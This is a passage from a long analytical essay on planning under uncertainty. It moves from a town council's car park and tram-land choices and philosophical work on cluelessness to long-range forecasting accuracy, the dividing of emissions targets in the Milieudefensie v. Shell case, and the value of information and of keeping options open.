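The council can still rank its options when the chance of a tram is only 11%. If it sells the strip, the chance of having the land when it needs it might fall from 80% to 40%, which would cut the chance of a tram from about 11% to 5%. The other nine steps are the same either way, so the council doesn't need to know much about them to see that keeping the land is better for the tram. If each of those steps had only a 50% chance of success, keeping the land would still double the chance of a tram, from about 0.08% to 0.16%, but the council should then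 pay much less to keep it.

Advisers can agree on how likely an outcome is and still disagree about what to do. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, imagine two people in 1997 forecasting whether North Korea will have nuclear weapons in ten years. One thinks the regime has a 20% chance of surviving and a 90% chance of building the bomb if it does. The other swaps the two figures, so both put the overall probability at 18%.

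Suppose the tram depends only on money and land, and two advisers both give it an 18% chance. The first thinks the money is 90% likely and the land 20%, so securing the land would raise the chance to 90%. The second thinks the money is 20% likely and the land 90%, so securing the land would raise it only to 20%. A council that asks its advisers only for the overall chance will miss this difference.

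Ranking fails when one choice affects two links in opposite directions. Suppose the town will meet its target only if drivers accept a charge for entering the centre and car ownership also falls. The car park gives drivers an alternative, so it raises the chance of the first from 50% to 60%. It also lowers the chance of the second, but the council's advisers can only say that the loss is between a twentieth and two fifths of that chance. The chance of meeting the target is therefore multiplied by between 0.72 and 1.14. The car park helps if the loss is less than a sixth and harms if it is more, so the council knows it needs a better estimate of that loss.

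### When the ranges overlap

Suppose the council's advisers give option A a 20 to 50% chance of reaching the target, and option B a 30 to 40% chance. They can't narrow either range with the evidence they have. The council could choose in several ways:

| What the council compares | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest chance | 20% | 30% | B |
| Highest chance | 50% | 40% | A |
| Midpoint | 35% | 35% | Tie |

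Each rule is defensible, but the choice between them depends on how cautious the council wants to be, which the target does not determine.

Planners can sometimes rank two options even when their ranges overlap. Suppose A's range were 25 to 45% and B's 20 to 40%, and the uncertainty in both came from the future price of fuel. A might then be five points better at every fuel price, in which case the council should choose it. Planners should compare the options under each assumption before they compare the ranges. This doesn't help with the original pair, because either option could be better. B is better if A's chance is really 20%, since B's is at least 30%, but A is better if its chance is really 50%, since B's is at most 40%.

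In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves considers what a person may do when the evidence supports a set of probabilities instead of one. Under a liberal rule, the council may choose either option, because neither is better under every probability in the set. Under a restrictive rule, it may choose neither, because each is worse than the other under some probabilities in the set. Under a third rule, it is indeterminate whether either choice is permissible. Greaves thinks the third rule best explains why such decisions feel uncomfortable. A council that has to vote can use only the liberal rule, which doesn't tell it which option to choose.

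Matching midpoints do not make A and B equal. If the two were equal, a small improvement to either would settle the choice. Suppose the bus company adds a service that raises B's range to 31 to 41%. A council that had considered them equal should now choose B, but most councillors would be as unsure as before.

### Effects that fade, last or grow

An effect's initial size may matter less than how long it lasts. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney models this for people who want to improve the world more than a thousand years from now, but his reasoning works for shorter periods too.

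He starts with an action that puts the world into a better state, and asks what could later cancel the difference it made. A later council could sell the strip of land, or the national government could order every town to reserve land for trams, in which case the town would have had the strip anyway. After either event, the 2026 decision no longer makes any difference. If such events happen at a constant rate of r per year, the chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt).

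Suppose the yearly rate is 3% for a sale and 2% for a national order, or 5% together. The last column of this table adds the possibility that the effect grows by 3% a year while it lasts, as it might if the council builds cycle lanes and each new cyclist encourages others:

| Yearly rate of cancelling events | Chance the decision still matters in 2034 | Chance it still matters in 2050 | Average effect in 2050 if it grows, compared with its initial size |
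|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 79% | 1.6 times |
| 5% | 67% | 30% | 0.6 times |
| 20% | 20% | 1% | 0.02 times |

The council can leave the effect out when it thinks about 2050 if the rate is 20% a year, but not if it is 1%. An early milestone shortens the time an action has to last. The strip has to stay free only until construction starts in 2034, so a decision with a 30% chance of lasting until 2050 can still be worth making.

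Over very long periods, the result can depend almost entirely on how often cancelling events occur. Tarsney compares spending $1 million on public health in poor countries, which he estimates would give people 10,000 extra years of healthy life, with spending it on reducing the risk of human extinction. He uses deliberately pessimistic figures for reducing extinction risk. If people stay on Earth and civilisation doesn't grow, reducing extinction risk does more good only if cancelling events occur less than once every 83 million years. If people settle other stars and the stakes grow with time, the threshold is once every 7,400 years. With more generous figures for the Earth-bound case, it is about once every 170 years. Nobody can measure these rates, so the model is more useful for identifying what the disagreement depends on than for settling it.

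An action can be useful without keeping the world in any particular state. In an example adapted from Tarsney, the share of trips made by car moves up or down by one percentage point each year at random. A measure that cuts the share by one point this year also lowers the expected share in 2050 by one point. By then, chance will typically have moved the share by about five points, so an evaluator couldn't detect the measure's effect in the 2050 traffic count. The council should still prefer the measure, because the direction of its effect is no harder to predict, even though the outcome is.

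### Unknown effects that cancel, and some that don't

Every choice also has effects that nobody can foresee. In one of Greaves's examples, someone stops to help an old lady across the road. This slightly delays both of them and the people they pass, which changes who meets whom and eventually which children people conceive. Those children's actions will matter far more than one safe crossing, and will have further effects of their own.

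These effects don't die away over time, and the actual gains and losses are very unlikely to cancel out, because the sum of many random gains and losses tends to move further from zero as their number grows. But before acting, the helper has no more reason to think that helping will lead to a future dictator than that walking past will. Every story about one choice has an equally plausible counterpart about the other. The unforeseeable effects therefore add nothing to the *expected* difference between the two choices, and the helper can ignore them. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness. A council deciding whether to move a bus stop by ten metres is in the same position.

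Greaves's argument relies on a principle of indifference, under which people should give two possibilities the same probability if they have no more reason to believe one than the other. Critics point out that the principle contradicts itself when applied without limits. If you know nothing about a book on a shelf, you might give a 50% chance to its being red, because it is either red or not, but you might also list ten possible colours and give red 10%. Greaves accepts that the unlimited principle is false, but thinks some restricted version must be true, since doctors rely on one when they interpret medical trials.

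She then describes a harder case, which she calls complex cluelessness, where there are specific reasons to think one option's wider effects will be better, other specific reasons to think they will be worse, and no clear way to weigh them. Her main example is a charity that gives out bed nets against malaria. Charity evaluators mostly count the young children whose lives the nets save. But saving them also changes the size of the population, which might do more good or harm than the nets do directly. And when foreigners pay for health services, citizens may put less pressure on their own government to provide them. The arguments on the two sides aren't symmetrical, so the principle of indifference doesn't justify giving them equal weight.

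The car park is a complex case because its effects on bus use and on car ownership happen for different reasons, at different speeds and to different people. If the council assumed that these effects cancel out, it would be treating the car park like the streetlights, which really make no difference to the target.

*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that the problem is worse than she believes. A philosopher who wants to defend all ordinary decisions may need an exact boundary between the two kinds of case, but a planner can use a rougher check and ask whether anyone can name a specific way the choice would affect the target.

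Greaves points out that many everyday decisions are complex in this sense, such as whether a government should raise taxes to pay for schools or which job a person should take, yet most people make them without much distress. She suggests that either the distress about charities is excessive or her account has missed its real source. But people may also be comfortable with a decision because they have stopped thinking about its distant effects.

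### Guessing anyway, and leaving effects out

Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, argues that people understand the distant consequences of their actions so poorly that an impartial altruist, someone who wants to do the most good for everyone, has no justification for preferring one action to another. *Announcing* (Tremlett and Aldred, June 2026) invited replies to his argument and offered up to $50,000 for a decisive objection or an original solution.

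The simplest reply is to make a single best guess and act on it. A councillor might estimate that the town has a 36% chance of reaching its target with the car park and 35% without it, and vote to build. In the discussion below the announcement, DiGiovanni objects that this means picking one number over many others for no reason. The commenter Arepo answers that every belief eventually rests on a judgement that nobody can justify further. Arepo adds that precise estimates work well in short-term decisions, and that long-term decisions don't differ from these in principle.

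Arepo is right that the council shouldn't refuse to estimate. But people who forecast next month's weather can check and correct their estimates, whereas the councillor won't find out about 2050 in time to do so. If another councillor could just as reasonably say 35% and 36%, the estimates are too weak to show that the car park is the better choice for meeting the target.

Arepo would also treat real unknowns as having an expected value of zero. DiGiovanni replies that not knowing whether the good effects outweigh the bad doesn't make them exactly equal. Whoever is right about effects nobody has thought of, the car park is a different case, because the council already has a specific reason to worry about car ownership.

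A third approach is bracketing, which roughly means setting aside the effects people are clueless about and deciding on the rest. The council would then judge the car park on its cost, the queues in the centre and the air that residents breathe over the next few years. This is a reasonable way to decide, but the effects the council sets aside include those that connect the car park to the 2050 target, so the mayor couldn't then give the target as the town's reason for building it.

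A planner has an easier question to answer than DiGiovanni's altruist, who has to consider all the consequences of an action, everywhere and for all time. The council only asks about trips into one town centre in one year, and it can look at other towns that have built such car parks. The altruist's problem comes up only if someone asks whether meeting the target would make the world better overall.

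### How well people forecast 25 years ahead

Many links in a backcast are forecasts, and most tests of forecasting cover no more than a few years. Tetlock and colleagues ran one of the few longer tests. They asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely each of about twenty countries was to declare itself a nuclear power, and carry out a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also asked about 40 possible border changes and secessions. They could score the last answers in 2022.

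They used the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. These are the average scores:

| Subject and years ahead | Specialists | Other forecasters | Always giving the true average rate | Always predicting no change |
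|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders, 5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 10 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Borders, 25 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

The fourth column is a demanding comparison because nobody could have known in advance how often such events would happen. The nuclear specialists still clearly beat it at 10 and 25 years. Over 25 years, they gave an average chance of 72% to the events that happened and 9% to those that didn't. Specialists on borders did no better than other forecasters. Over 25 years, they gave an average chance of 37% to the events that happened and 14% to those that didn't.

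This is real skill, but the evidence for it is thin. The result depends heavily on India, Pakistan and North Korea, the only countries that changed their nuclear status. Forecasters spent roughly a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues chose things that change slowly, to give forecasters a chance. They think it far-fetched that anyone could name the American president 25 years ahead.

They found that averaging several people's forecasts improved accuracy, most of all at 25 years, and a council can do this at almost no cost. They also found that people tended to underestimate how risk adds up. Forecasters who gave an event at least a 10% chance of happening in the first five years mostly raised their later estimates by too little. A council could make the same mistake about its strip of land, because a cancelling rate of only 5% a year means a 70% chance that the decision no longer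 matters by 2050.

Discussion may not narrow the range of forecasts much. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) compares forecasts of threats to humanity by specialists and by people with strong forecasting records. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about the long-run threat from AI. Four months of discussion, with rewards for sharing their best arguments, changed neither group's views much.

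Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains that many older forecasts provide little further evidence, because they are too vague to score or concern quantities that nobody measures reliably any more. We can check a 1980 forecast that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000. It was about 6.15 billion, so the forecast was only 3% too high.

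### Which links the evidence supports

Population is one of the safer links in a backcast, because most people who will be adults in twenty years have already been born. A town's population is harder to forecast than the world's, since people move in and out. The nuclear forecasts give some support to links where change is slow and specialists know what drives it, such as whether the town will still have its power station in 2035. They give very little support to a link such as "the ministry approves a grant in 2033", which depends on two or three elections and a budget that doesn't exist yet.

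The evidence is weakest for the links that matter most when comparing options. Tetlock's forecasters estimated whether something would happen, but a council needs to know what difference its own choice would make. Nobody can score an estimate of that difference directly, because the town will either build the car park or not, and nobody can observe what 2050 would have been like under the other choice. A specialist who correctly predicts that car ownership will fall may still be wrong about whether the car park slows the fall.

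Comparisons with similar towns are better evidence for this. They can show within a year or two how many drivers take the bus, but they will take much longer to show whether families keep an extra car, because many people only reconsider that when the car wears out or they move house. The council will therefore learn about the benefit well before the harm, and a review after two years could make the car park look better than it is.

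## When a shared target does not say what one actor should do

The council could learn more about its car park by watching drivers in similar towns, but other doubts remain however much a planner learns about effects. Suppose the country must halve its emissions by 2035, and the town's engineers know to the tonne what a new gas-fired heating plant would emit. They still can't say whether the plant fits the target, because nobody has decided what share of the country's remaining emissions the town is allowed. A commuter town might ask for a smaller cut because it already emits little, and a town with a steelworks might ask for the same because it makes steel for everybody else.

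Before a planner can use a shared target to test the choices of one firm, city or person, someone has to divide the total into shares. The target doesn't include a rule for dividing it.

### Two countries and three rules

Take a rich country with 50 million people and a poor one with 150 million. The rich country emits 500 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and has a national income of €2.4 trillion. The poor country emits 300 million tonnes and has an income of €0.6 trillion. They agree to halve their joint emissions, from 800 million tonnes to 400 million. This is what each may then emit under three common rules, in millions of tonnes:

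| Rule | Rich country | Poor country |
|---|---|---|
| Equal percentage cuts | 250 (a 50% cut) | 150 (a 50% cut) |
| Cuts in proportion to national income | 180 (a 64% cut) | 220 (a 27% cut) |
| Equal shares per person | 100 (an 80% cut) | 300 (no cut) |

Each rule adds up to 400 million, and each is defensible. Equal percentage cuts require the same relative effort from everyone, though they also reward a country for having emitted a lot in the past. The income rule puts the largest burden on those who can best afford it. Equal shares per person treat the air as common property.

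Suppose each country wants to build a gas power station that would emit 5 million tonnes a year. Without these stations, the rich country is on course to emit 200 million tonnes in the target year and the poor one 210 million. The rich country's station passes under equal percentages and fails under the other two rules, while the poor country's does the opposite. Each government can therefore find a rule that lets it build. If each then uses the whole share that its preferred rule allows, both will claim to have met the target, but their combined emissions will be 550 million tonnes, which is 150 million above it.

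The rules give the same answer about some options. None of them lets the rich country emit more than 250 million tonnes, so a plan that exceeded that limit would fail whichever rule the country chose. If the joint target were zero, each country's share would also be zero, unless one of them paid to remove carbon dioxide from the air. Disputes about shares therefore mostly concern the years before zero, and a planner can work out the last sale date for boilers without first deciding how to share emissions.

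### A court orders 45%

A Dutch lawsuit shows how hard it is to derive one company's target from a world total. Milieudefensie, the Dutch branch of Friends of the Earth, and other organisations summoned Shell to court in April 2019, according to the timeline in Shell's *Climate Case* (2026). They wanted the company to cut its emissions by 45% between 2019 and 2030.

Companies usually count emissions in three parts. Scope 1 comes from their own installations, scope 2 from making the electricity and heat they buy, and scope 3 from everything else in their supply chain, including customers' use of their products. About 95% of the emissions Shell reports are scope 3, according to The Hague Court of Appeal (2024), which later heard the case. The same tonne of emissions can therefore appear in several accounts. When a bus in the town burns Shell's diesel, the carbon dioxide is scope 1 for the bus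 company and scope 3 for Shell, and also counts towards the country's total. Even a complete agreement among countries would not determine any company's share.

In May 2021, The Hague District Court (2021) ordered Shell to cut its group-wide emissions by a net 45% from 2019 levels by the end of 2030. The judges relied on a rule in the Dutch Civil Code that people and companies must observe an unwritten standard of care towards others, and interpreted it using human rights and UN principles for business. Shell had to achieve the reduction at its own installations and make a serious effort to achieve it among its suppliers and customers.

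The 45% came from the IPCC, whose 2018 report found that global emissions fall by about that much between 2010 and 2030 in pathways that hold warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot. The order applied the global percentage to one company and moved the base year to 2019. The IPCC's 2022 report put the global cut from 2019 at 48%, with most pathways between 36% and 69%.

### A duty without a percentage

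The Hague Court of Appeal overturned the order in November 2024, although it agreed with much of the reasoning behind it. It held that protection from dangerous climate change is a human right, and that companies have a duty to help provide it that can go beyond obeying existing climate laws. It expected more of Shell than of most companies because Shell has been a major seller of fossil fuels for over a century, but it could not determine what percentage reduction to impose.

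The court didn't need to set a specific percentage for Shell's scope 1 and 2 emissions, because it saw no sign that Shell was about to break a duty to cut them by 45%. Shell already planned to halve these emissions between 2016 and 2030, which is a 48% cut from 2019, and by the end of 2023 it had cut them by 31% from their 2016 level.

Scope 3 was harder. The judges accepted that the world has to cut emissions by 45% but pointed out that this is an average, so some sectors and countries must do more and others less. In the IEA's 2023 pathway, emissions fall between 2022 and 2030 by almost half in electricity, around 40% in buildings, around 25% in transport and 20% in industry. Shell sells a lot of its fuel to drivers and households, and Milieudefensie did not contest that Shell's mix of products and customers differs from the global mix.

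The judges also gave an example of how a cut by Shell could do harm. If a factory stops burning another company's coal and buys Shell's gas, Shell's scope 3 emissions rise while the world's may fall. The example doesn't show that Shell's sales usually reduce the world's emissions. That depends on what each buyer would have burned otherwise and how long the new gas pipes and power stations stay in use.

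European legislators avoided the same problem by limiting total emissions from power stations and large factories and making companies buy allowances within that limit. The total holds without anyone setting a percentage for each firm. The judges noted that EU law sets no such percentage for Shell, and won't for the foreseeable future.

Next they looked for a percentage for oil and gas as an industry. The two sides had supplied plenty, and these are some of the cuts by 2030 that the judgment lists:

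| Origin of the figure | Oil | Gas |
|---|---|---|
| EU climate laws, cited by Shell | 12% | 18% |
| IEA pathway, 2021 | 35% | 18% |
| IEA pathway, 2023 update | 28% | 23% |
| UNEP's yearly cuts, added up by Milieudefensie | 36% | 28% |
| IISD | 30% | 30% |
| IPCC low-demand pathway, as Milieudefensie read it | 47% | 47% |
| Tyndall Centre, poorest producing countries | 14% | 14% |
| Tyndall Centre, richest producing countries | 74% | 74% |

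Some of these figures measure production and others emissions, and they cover different parts of the world. The judges found them too far apart and too unstable, since the IEA had changed its numbers within two years. They were unwilling to turn a forecast into a legal duty for one company, a use its makers never intended.

Milieudefensie appealed to the precautionary principle, under which scientific doubt about a danger does not excuse inaction. The judges replied that nobody doubted what carbon dioxide does, and that the doubt was about which standard applied to Shell. This seems right, and it makes the question of Shell's share different from the question of the town car park's effect, because better climate science alone would not settle which standard applies to Shell.

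### Can a range support a minimum?

Experts who disagree about the right cut may still agree on a minimum. Milieudefensie argued that, since nobody had agreed how to divide the cuts, every company should make at least the average one. It added that energy causes about four fifths of the world's carbon dioxide emissions, and that fairness might require a company like Shell to cut more than 45%.

A target of cutting world emissions by 45% by 2030 implies a minimum cut in oil and gas only when combined with an assumption about how fast other emissions can fall. In its account of the case, Milieudefensie (2026) attributes 48% of world emissions to oil and gas and 81% to all fossil fuels, which leaves 33% for coal. If coal and everything else fell to zero by 2030, the world would meet the target without any cut in oil and gas, though nobody expects that. If coal emissions fell by 60%, as in the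 IEA's 2021 pathway, and emissions from everything other than fossil fuels halved, oil and gas emissions would have to fall by about a third. There is therefore a good case for some minimum cut across the industry, but it depends on a judgement about how fast people can give up coal, and it doesn't settle which oil companies should make the cut.

Milieudefensie had asked for a cut of 35% or 25% in case the judges rejected 45%. It took these fallback figures from IEA scenarios that keep warming below 2°C and reach zero emissions in 2060 or 2070. It also converted the figures of the experts on both sides to a 2019 base. The cuts then ranged from 28.5% to 51.7% for oil and from 30.1% to 50.5% for gas. All of these cuts exceed 25%, so a court that accepted them could have ordered a 25% cut from the industry without choosing between the experts.

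Shell disputed the conversion, and the 12% for oil in the EU figures would make the minimum much lower. Shell argued more broadly that an average can't bind a company with an unusual mix of fuels and customers. The judges rejected all three percentages.

A 25% order would have required little anyway, because Shell's reported emissions had already fallen 26%, from 1,631 million tonnes in 2019 to 1,204 million in 2023. The order would mainly have stopped them from rising again, which was a real possibility because Shell planned to hold oil production steady until 2030 and to sell 20–30% more liquefied gas than in 2022. Minimums are also too weak in the case of the two countries. If each country makes only the smallest cut that any of the rules requires of it, the rich one cuts 50% and the poor one nothing, and together they emit 550 million tonnes instead of 400 million.

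### If somebody else sells the fuel

Shell also argued that the order would do nothing for the climate. About two thirds of the emissions from burning the fuel it sells come from oil and gas that other companies produce and Shell resells. If it stopped reselling some of that fuel, Shell argued, other traders would sell it instead.

The figures in the judgment show how easily this could happen. A 45% cut from 2019 would limit Shell's emissions to about 897 million tonnes, 307 million less than in 2023. Resold fuel accounted for 559 million tonnes that year. Shell could have met the order by giving up a little over half of its resale business, without any more oil staying in the ground.

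Shell's economic expert, Richard Druce, compared this with the 2001 bankruptcy of Enron, a large energy trader. He found that the bankruptcy affected the oil market for only a few months before other traders took over. Milieudefensie replied that Shell is harder to replace because it also owns ships, refineries and storage and lends money to producers. The judges answered that Shell could keep offering those services to whoever sold the fuel in its place.

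Milieudefensie's own experts, Erickson and Green, cited research on what would happen if the United States stopped issuing licences to extract fossil fuels. For every 100 barrels the country didn't produce, the world would burn 20 to 60 fewer, because prices would rise and other producers would replace only part of the loss. The judges didn't reject this, but said it concerned production in a whole region, not one company's sales. If a trader stops reselling 100 barrels that somebody has already pumped, another trader can sell all of them. The judges concluded that Milieudefensie had not shown that the order would reduce emissions, and they considered any warning it might send to other investors too speculative to count.

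A company can also reduce its reported emissions by selling oil fields. Emissions from burning the oil and gas that Shell produces fell by 43% between 2019 and 2023, which the court attributed to sales of production businesses. The new owners have presumably kept pumping. Milieudefensie asked the judges to rule out this way of complying, but they refused to consider the request because the group had not filed its own appeal. It had also not challenged the part of the 2021 judgment that let Shell choose how to comply. The law firm Freshfields' *Milieudefensie v. Shell* (2024) attributes the outcome largely to how narrowly Milieudefensie had framed its claim, especially its focus on one percentage.

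The finding about resale is therefore limited to trading. Other suppliers can replace all of a cut in trading, but on the evidence before the court they replace only 40 to 80% of a cut in production. In April 2026, Milieudefensie announced a second case, which aims to stop Shell developing oil and gas resources. This case would not depend on a percentage for Shell's sales, but the judges would have to consider the dispute over new fields. Shell calls the new claim unrealistic and unreasonable.

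### Before the Supreme Court

The Dutch Supreme Court heard the first case on 22 May 2026. It won't work out a percentage from the evidence, because its task is to check whether the appeal judges applied the law correctly and gave sufficient reasons.

Roger Cox, a lawyer for Milieudefensie, argued that the appeal judges had changed standards halfway. He said they used a broad standard, drawing on human rights and international guidelines, to decide that Shell had a duty, but looked only for scientific agreement on a number to decide what the duty required. Cox called the two questions "two sides of the same normative coin". Shell argued that lawmakers, not courts, should set limits for a company, as Insurance Journal's *Shell in Top Dutch Court Fight Over Call to Slash Emissions* (2026) reports.

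Cox has a point, because a company's fair share is partly a moral question, and scientists were never likely to agree on it. Judges often have to put a figure on a vague duty, as when they award damages for pain, but then they have earlier awards to compare with. The first judge to set a percentage for an oil company would have to choose a rule for dividing the shared target, and that rule would in effect apply to the company's competitors too. Shell's current duty is very hard to use as a test, since hardly any single investment would clearly break it.

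An Advocate General, an independent adviser to the court, gives an opinion before the judges rule. Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026) expected the opinion between October 2026 and March 2027, and the judgment between April and September 2027. No opinion seems to have come out by early December 2026. Even if Milieudefensie wins, Shell will have at most about three and a half years until the end of 2030.

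On 25 June 2026, a Paris court ruled that TotalEnergies must account for the emissions from customers burning its oil and gas (Sarliève, 2026, *Courts Are Doing Their Part on Climate. But Is Anyone Else?*). Deciding that a company must count these emissions is easier than deciding how far it must cut them, because counting them doesn't require a rule for dividing the shared target among emitters.

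### How companies choose their own percentage

Many companies set climate targets without a court order, and they have to choose a rule too. The simplest rule is for each company to cut its emissions by the same percentage as the world must. The Science Based Targets initiative, which checks companies' targets, has described this as the minimum for good practice on scope 3 emissions. The rule is easy to check and hard to manipulate, but it assumes that each company's past emissions are a fair starting point and ignores whether the company gains or loses customers.

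Other companies copy their sector's emissions per unit of output, usually called its intensity. Suppose the electricity companies of a country emit 100 million tonnes in 2025, at 400 grams per kilowatt-hour. In a pathway for 2035, they sell 20% more electricity at 200 grams and emit 60 million tonnes. Two of these companies each sell 25 billion kilowatt-hours and emit 10 million tonnes in 2025. By 2035 one has grown to 45 billion and the other has shrunk to 15 billion. Their limits for 2035, in millions of tonnes, are:

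| Rule | Growing company | Shrinking company |
|---|---|---|
| Same percentage cut as the sector (40%) | 6 | 6 |
| Same intensity as the sector (200 grams) | 9 | 3 |

Under equal percentages, the shrinking company can meet its target without making its power stations any cleaner, because losing customers cuts its emissions enough. The growing company has to get down to 133 grams per kilowatt-hour. Under equal intensity, both have to halve their emissions per kilowatt-hour, and the growing company may emit 9 million tonnes instead of the 6 million allowed under equal percentages. Either rule gives a combined total of 12 million tonnes, but if each company picks the rule that suits it, the total is 15 million. Some sector methods ask more of companies that gain market share, which brings the growing company's limit back towards 6 million.

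An intensity target also relies on a forecast of sales. If the sector sold 400 billion kilowatt-hours in 2035 instead of the forecast 300 billion, it would emit 80 million tonnes instead of 60 million, even if every company met its target of 200 grams per kilowatt-hour.

A fuel supplier could instead base its target on who buys its fuel. If it sold 60% of its fuel for transport, 20% for buildings and 20% for industry, the IEA's sector figures would give it a cut of about 27% between 2022 and 2030. This answers the appeal judges' complaint that a world average ignores who buys the fuel. But the method assumes that the company keeps its share of each market and that its customers change at the average speed. It would also need a correction for coal, which accounts for part of the cuts in those sectors.

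The Tyndall Centre bases its figures on each country's ability to pay. Rich producing countries would cut oil and gas output by 74% by 2030 and stop in 2034, countries in the middle would cut by 28% and stop in 2043, and the poorest would cut by 14% and stop in 2050. A company that pumped half its oil in the richest countries and half in the middle group would have to cut by 51%. It could lower that figure by moving production to poorer countries, so the rule works better for governments than for companies.

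Shell's main targets for its customers' emissions have been for intensity, meaning emissions per unit of energy sold. In 2021 it aimed to cut intensity by 20% by 2030, 45% by 2035 and 100% by 2050, all relative to 2016. In 2024 it loosened the 2030 target to 15–20% and dropped the 2035 one, citing uncertainty about the pace of the energy transition. A company can meet an intensity target without selling less oil. If it sells 100 units of fossil energy and adds 25 units of wind power, its intensity falls by 20%, but its customers burn as much fossil fuel as before. Shell has partly addressed this with a new ambition to cut emissions from customers' use of its oil products by 15–20% between 2021 and 2030, which does require it to sell less oil.

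Shell described its 2021 targets as moving "in step with society", so it expects its share to follow demand. Shell says on its website that its operating plan covers three years and its outlook ten, and that neither can reflect its 2050 target. It also warns of a significant risk of missing that target if society isn't at net zero by then. Given this condition, the target can hardly count against any investment this year, because a manager who expects the world to miss net zero can approve investments in whatever customers are likely to buy.

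## What to do when the answer is "I don't know"

More research would help the town council with its car park, because the council needs to find out how drivers behave. A Shell manager who gets no guidance from the company's 2050 target needs someone to decide how much of the world's emissions cut Shell has to make, and more climate science would not help with that.

Before choosing a response, a planner should therefore ask what would allow the test to give an answer:

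| Why there is no guidance | What would give an answer | What to do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| People dispute the target, or it is too vague | A choice or a compromise | Take steps that suit every version, or aim for a nearer target |
| There is so much slack that every option passes | Nothing, until the slack shrinks | Decide on cost and near-term benefits, and set a date to look again |
| No option can reach the target | A new target | Rank options by how far they miss, if a near miss has value |
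| Nobody knows how the option affects the target | Evidence, if it can arrive in time | Keep the choice open, or take steps that work either way |
| Nobody has divided a shared target | A rule for dividing it | Do what every plausible rule requires |

More than one row can apply to the same choice. If residents and shopkeepers are still arguing about whether they want fewer cars or more visitors, the council should settle that before it pays for a study of car trips.

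### What it is worth to find out

The value of information is how much better a planner can expect to do by learning something before choosing. Suppose option A pays 100 or 0 with equal chance, and option B pays 40 for certain. A planner who has to choose now should take A, which pays 50 on average. If she could learn A's result first, she would take A if it pays 100 and B otherwise, for an average of 70. Learning the result is therefore worth 20, the most she should pay for it.

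Real studies make mistakes, which lowers their value:

| How often the study is right about A | Average payoff with the study | Value of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 70 | 20 |
| 90% of the time | 65 | 15 |
| 80% | 60 | 10 |
| 60% | 50 | 0 |

A study is worth paying for only if some result would change the choice. The study in the last row is right more often than not, but it is worth nothing. Even after an unfavourable report, A has a 40% chance of paying 100, which makes it worth the same as B, so the planner has no reason to switch.

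This calculation needs a probability for A, which people who say "I don't know" may not have, but a rough range can be enough. Suppose one councillor gives A a 30% chance of paying 100 and her colleague gives it a 60% chance. She prefers B and he prefers A, but a perfect study is worth 18 to her and 16 to him, and it is worth at least 16 at every chance in between. Both should therefore vote for the study if it costs 15.

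For the car park, the council would have to find out whether the loss on car ownership is above or below a sixth, the point at which the car park stops helping. Its advisers put the loss between a twentieth and two fifths. A survey of other towns that measured the loss only to within a fifth either way would usually leave the council still unsure. The council might learn more by renting a field and running the car park as a trial for five years, although some families take longer than that to give up a second car.

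### Keeping the choice open

Sometimes the information will arrive anyway, and the council only has to avoid closing off its options before then. Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed whether to build on a natural area before anyone knows how much people will value it untouched. They showed that a planner who replaces the uncertain benefits with their averages will build too often, because she can build later if she waits but can't undo a building she regrets. Claude Henry published a similar argument the same year.

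Suppose a developer offers the council €4 million for the strip of land. Within five years the council will learn whether the national government will pay for trams in towns of this size, and it thinks a grant is as likely as not. If the town gets the grant, the strip is worth €7 million to it; otherwise the strip is worth only what a developer will pay.

A council that thinks it has to make a final decision now compares €4 million with half of €7 million and sells. If it waits, it ends up with either €7 million or €4 million, an average of €5.5 million. The difference of €1.5 million is the option value. Waiting is justified as long as holding the strip costs less than €300,000 a year, including the interest the council could have earned on the sale proceeds.

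Waiting has no such value if nobody will learn anything in the meantime, or if people can learn only by acting. If a town has never run a bus on a reserved lane, postponing the lane won't show how many residents would use such a bus. Waiting can also close off options. Waiting five years would use up most of the time left before tram construction has to start in 2034.

### Britain waits for hydrogen

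British governments have spent years keeping one choice of this kind open. About 85% of the country's nearly 30 million homes burn natural gas, according to the UK government's *Hydrogen heating* (2024). The gas network might one day carry hydrogen, which releases no carbon dioxide when it burns, so households could keep a boiler. The main alternatives are heat pumps and heat networks, which pipe hot water to many buildings from a shared source. Ministers promised to decide on hydrogen's role in 2026, and planned trials to provide evidence:

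| Trial | Planned size | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Whitby, Cheshire | About 2,000 homes | Called off in 2023 |
| Redcar, north-east England | A village trial | Scrapped in December 2023 |
| "Hydrogen town" | A whole town | Postponed in May 2024 until after the decision |
| Levenmouth, Fife | About 300 homes | Pipes laid; three years behind schedule |

Many Whitby residents opposed a hydrogen heating trial in their area, according to edie's *UK struggling to get hydrogen home heating trials off the ground*. The government put off the town pilot after scrapping the Redcar trial, according to Energy Voice's *Further doubts on hydrogen home heating as town pilot delayed*. In Fife, The Courier's *£32 million hydrogen pipeline is world first for Fife* reports that 8.4 km of pipes are complete. The gas company SGN announced in *Pioneering H100 Fife project passes major milestones* that it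 had received a safety letter from the national regulator and was preparing to connect homes.

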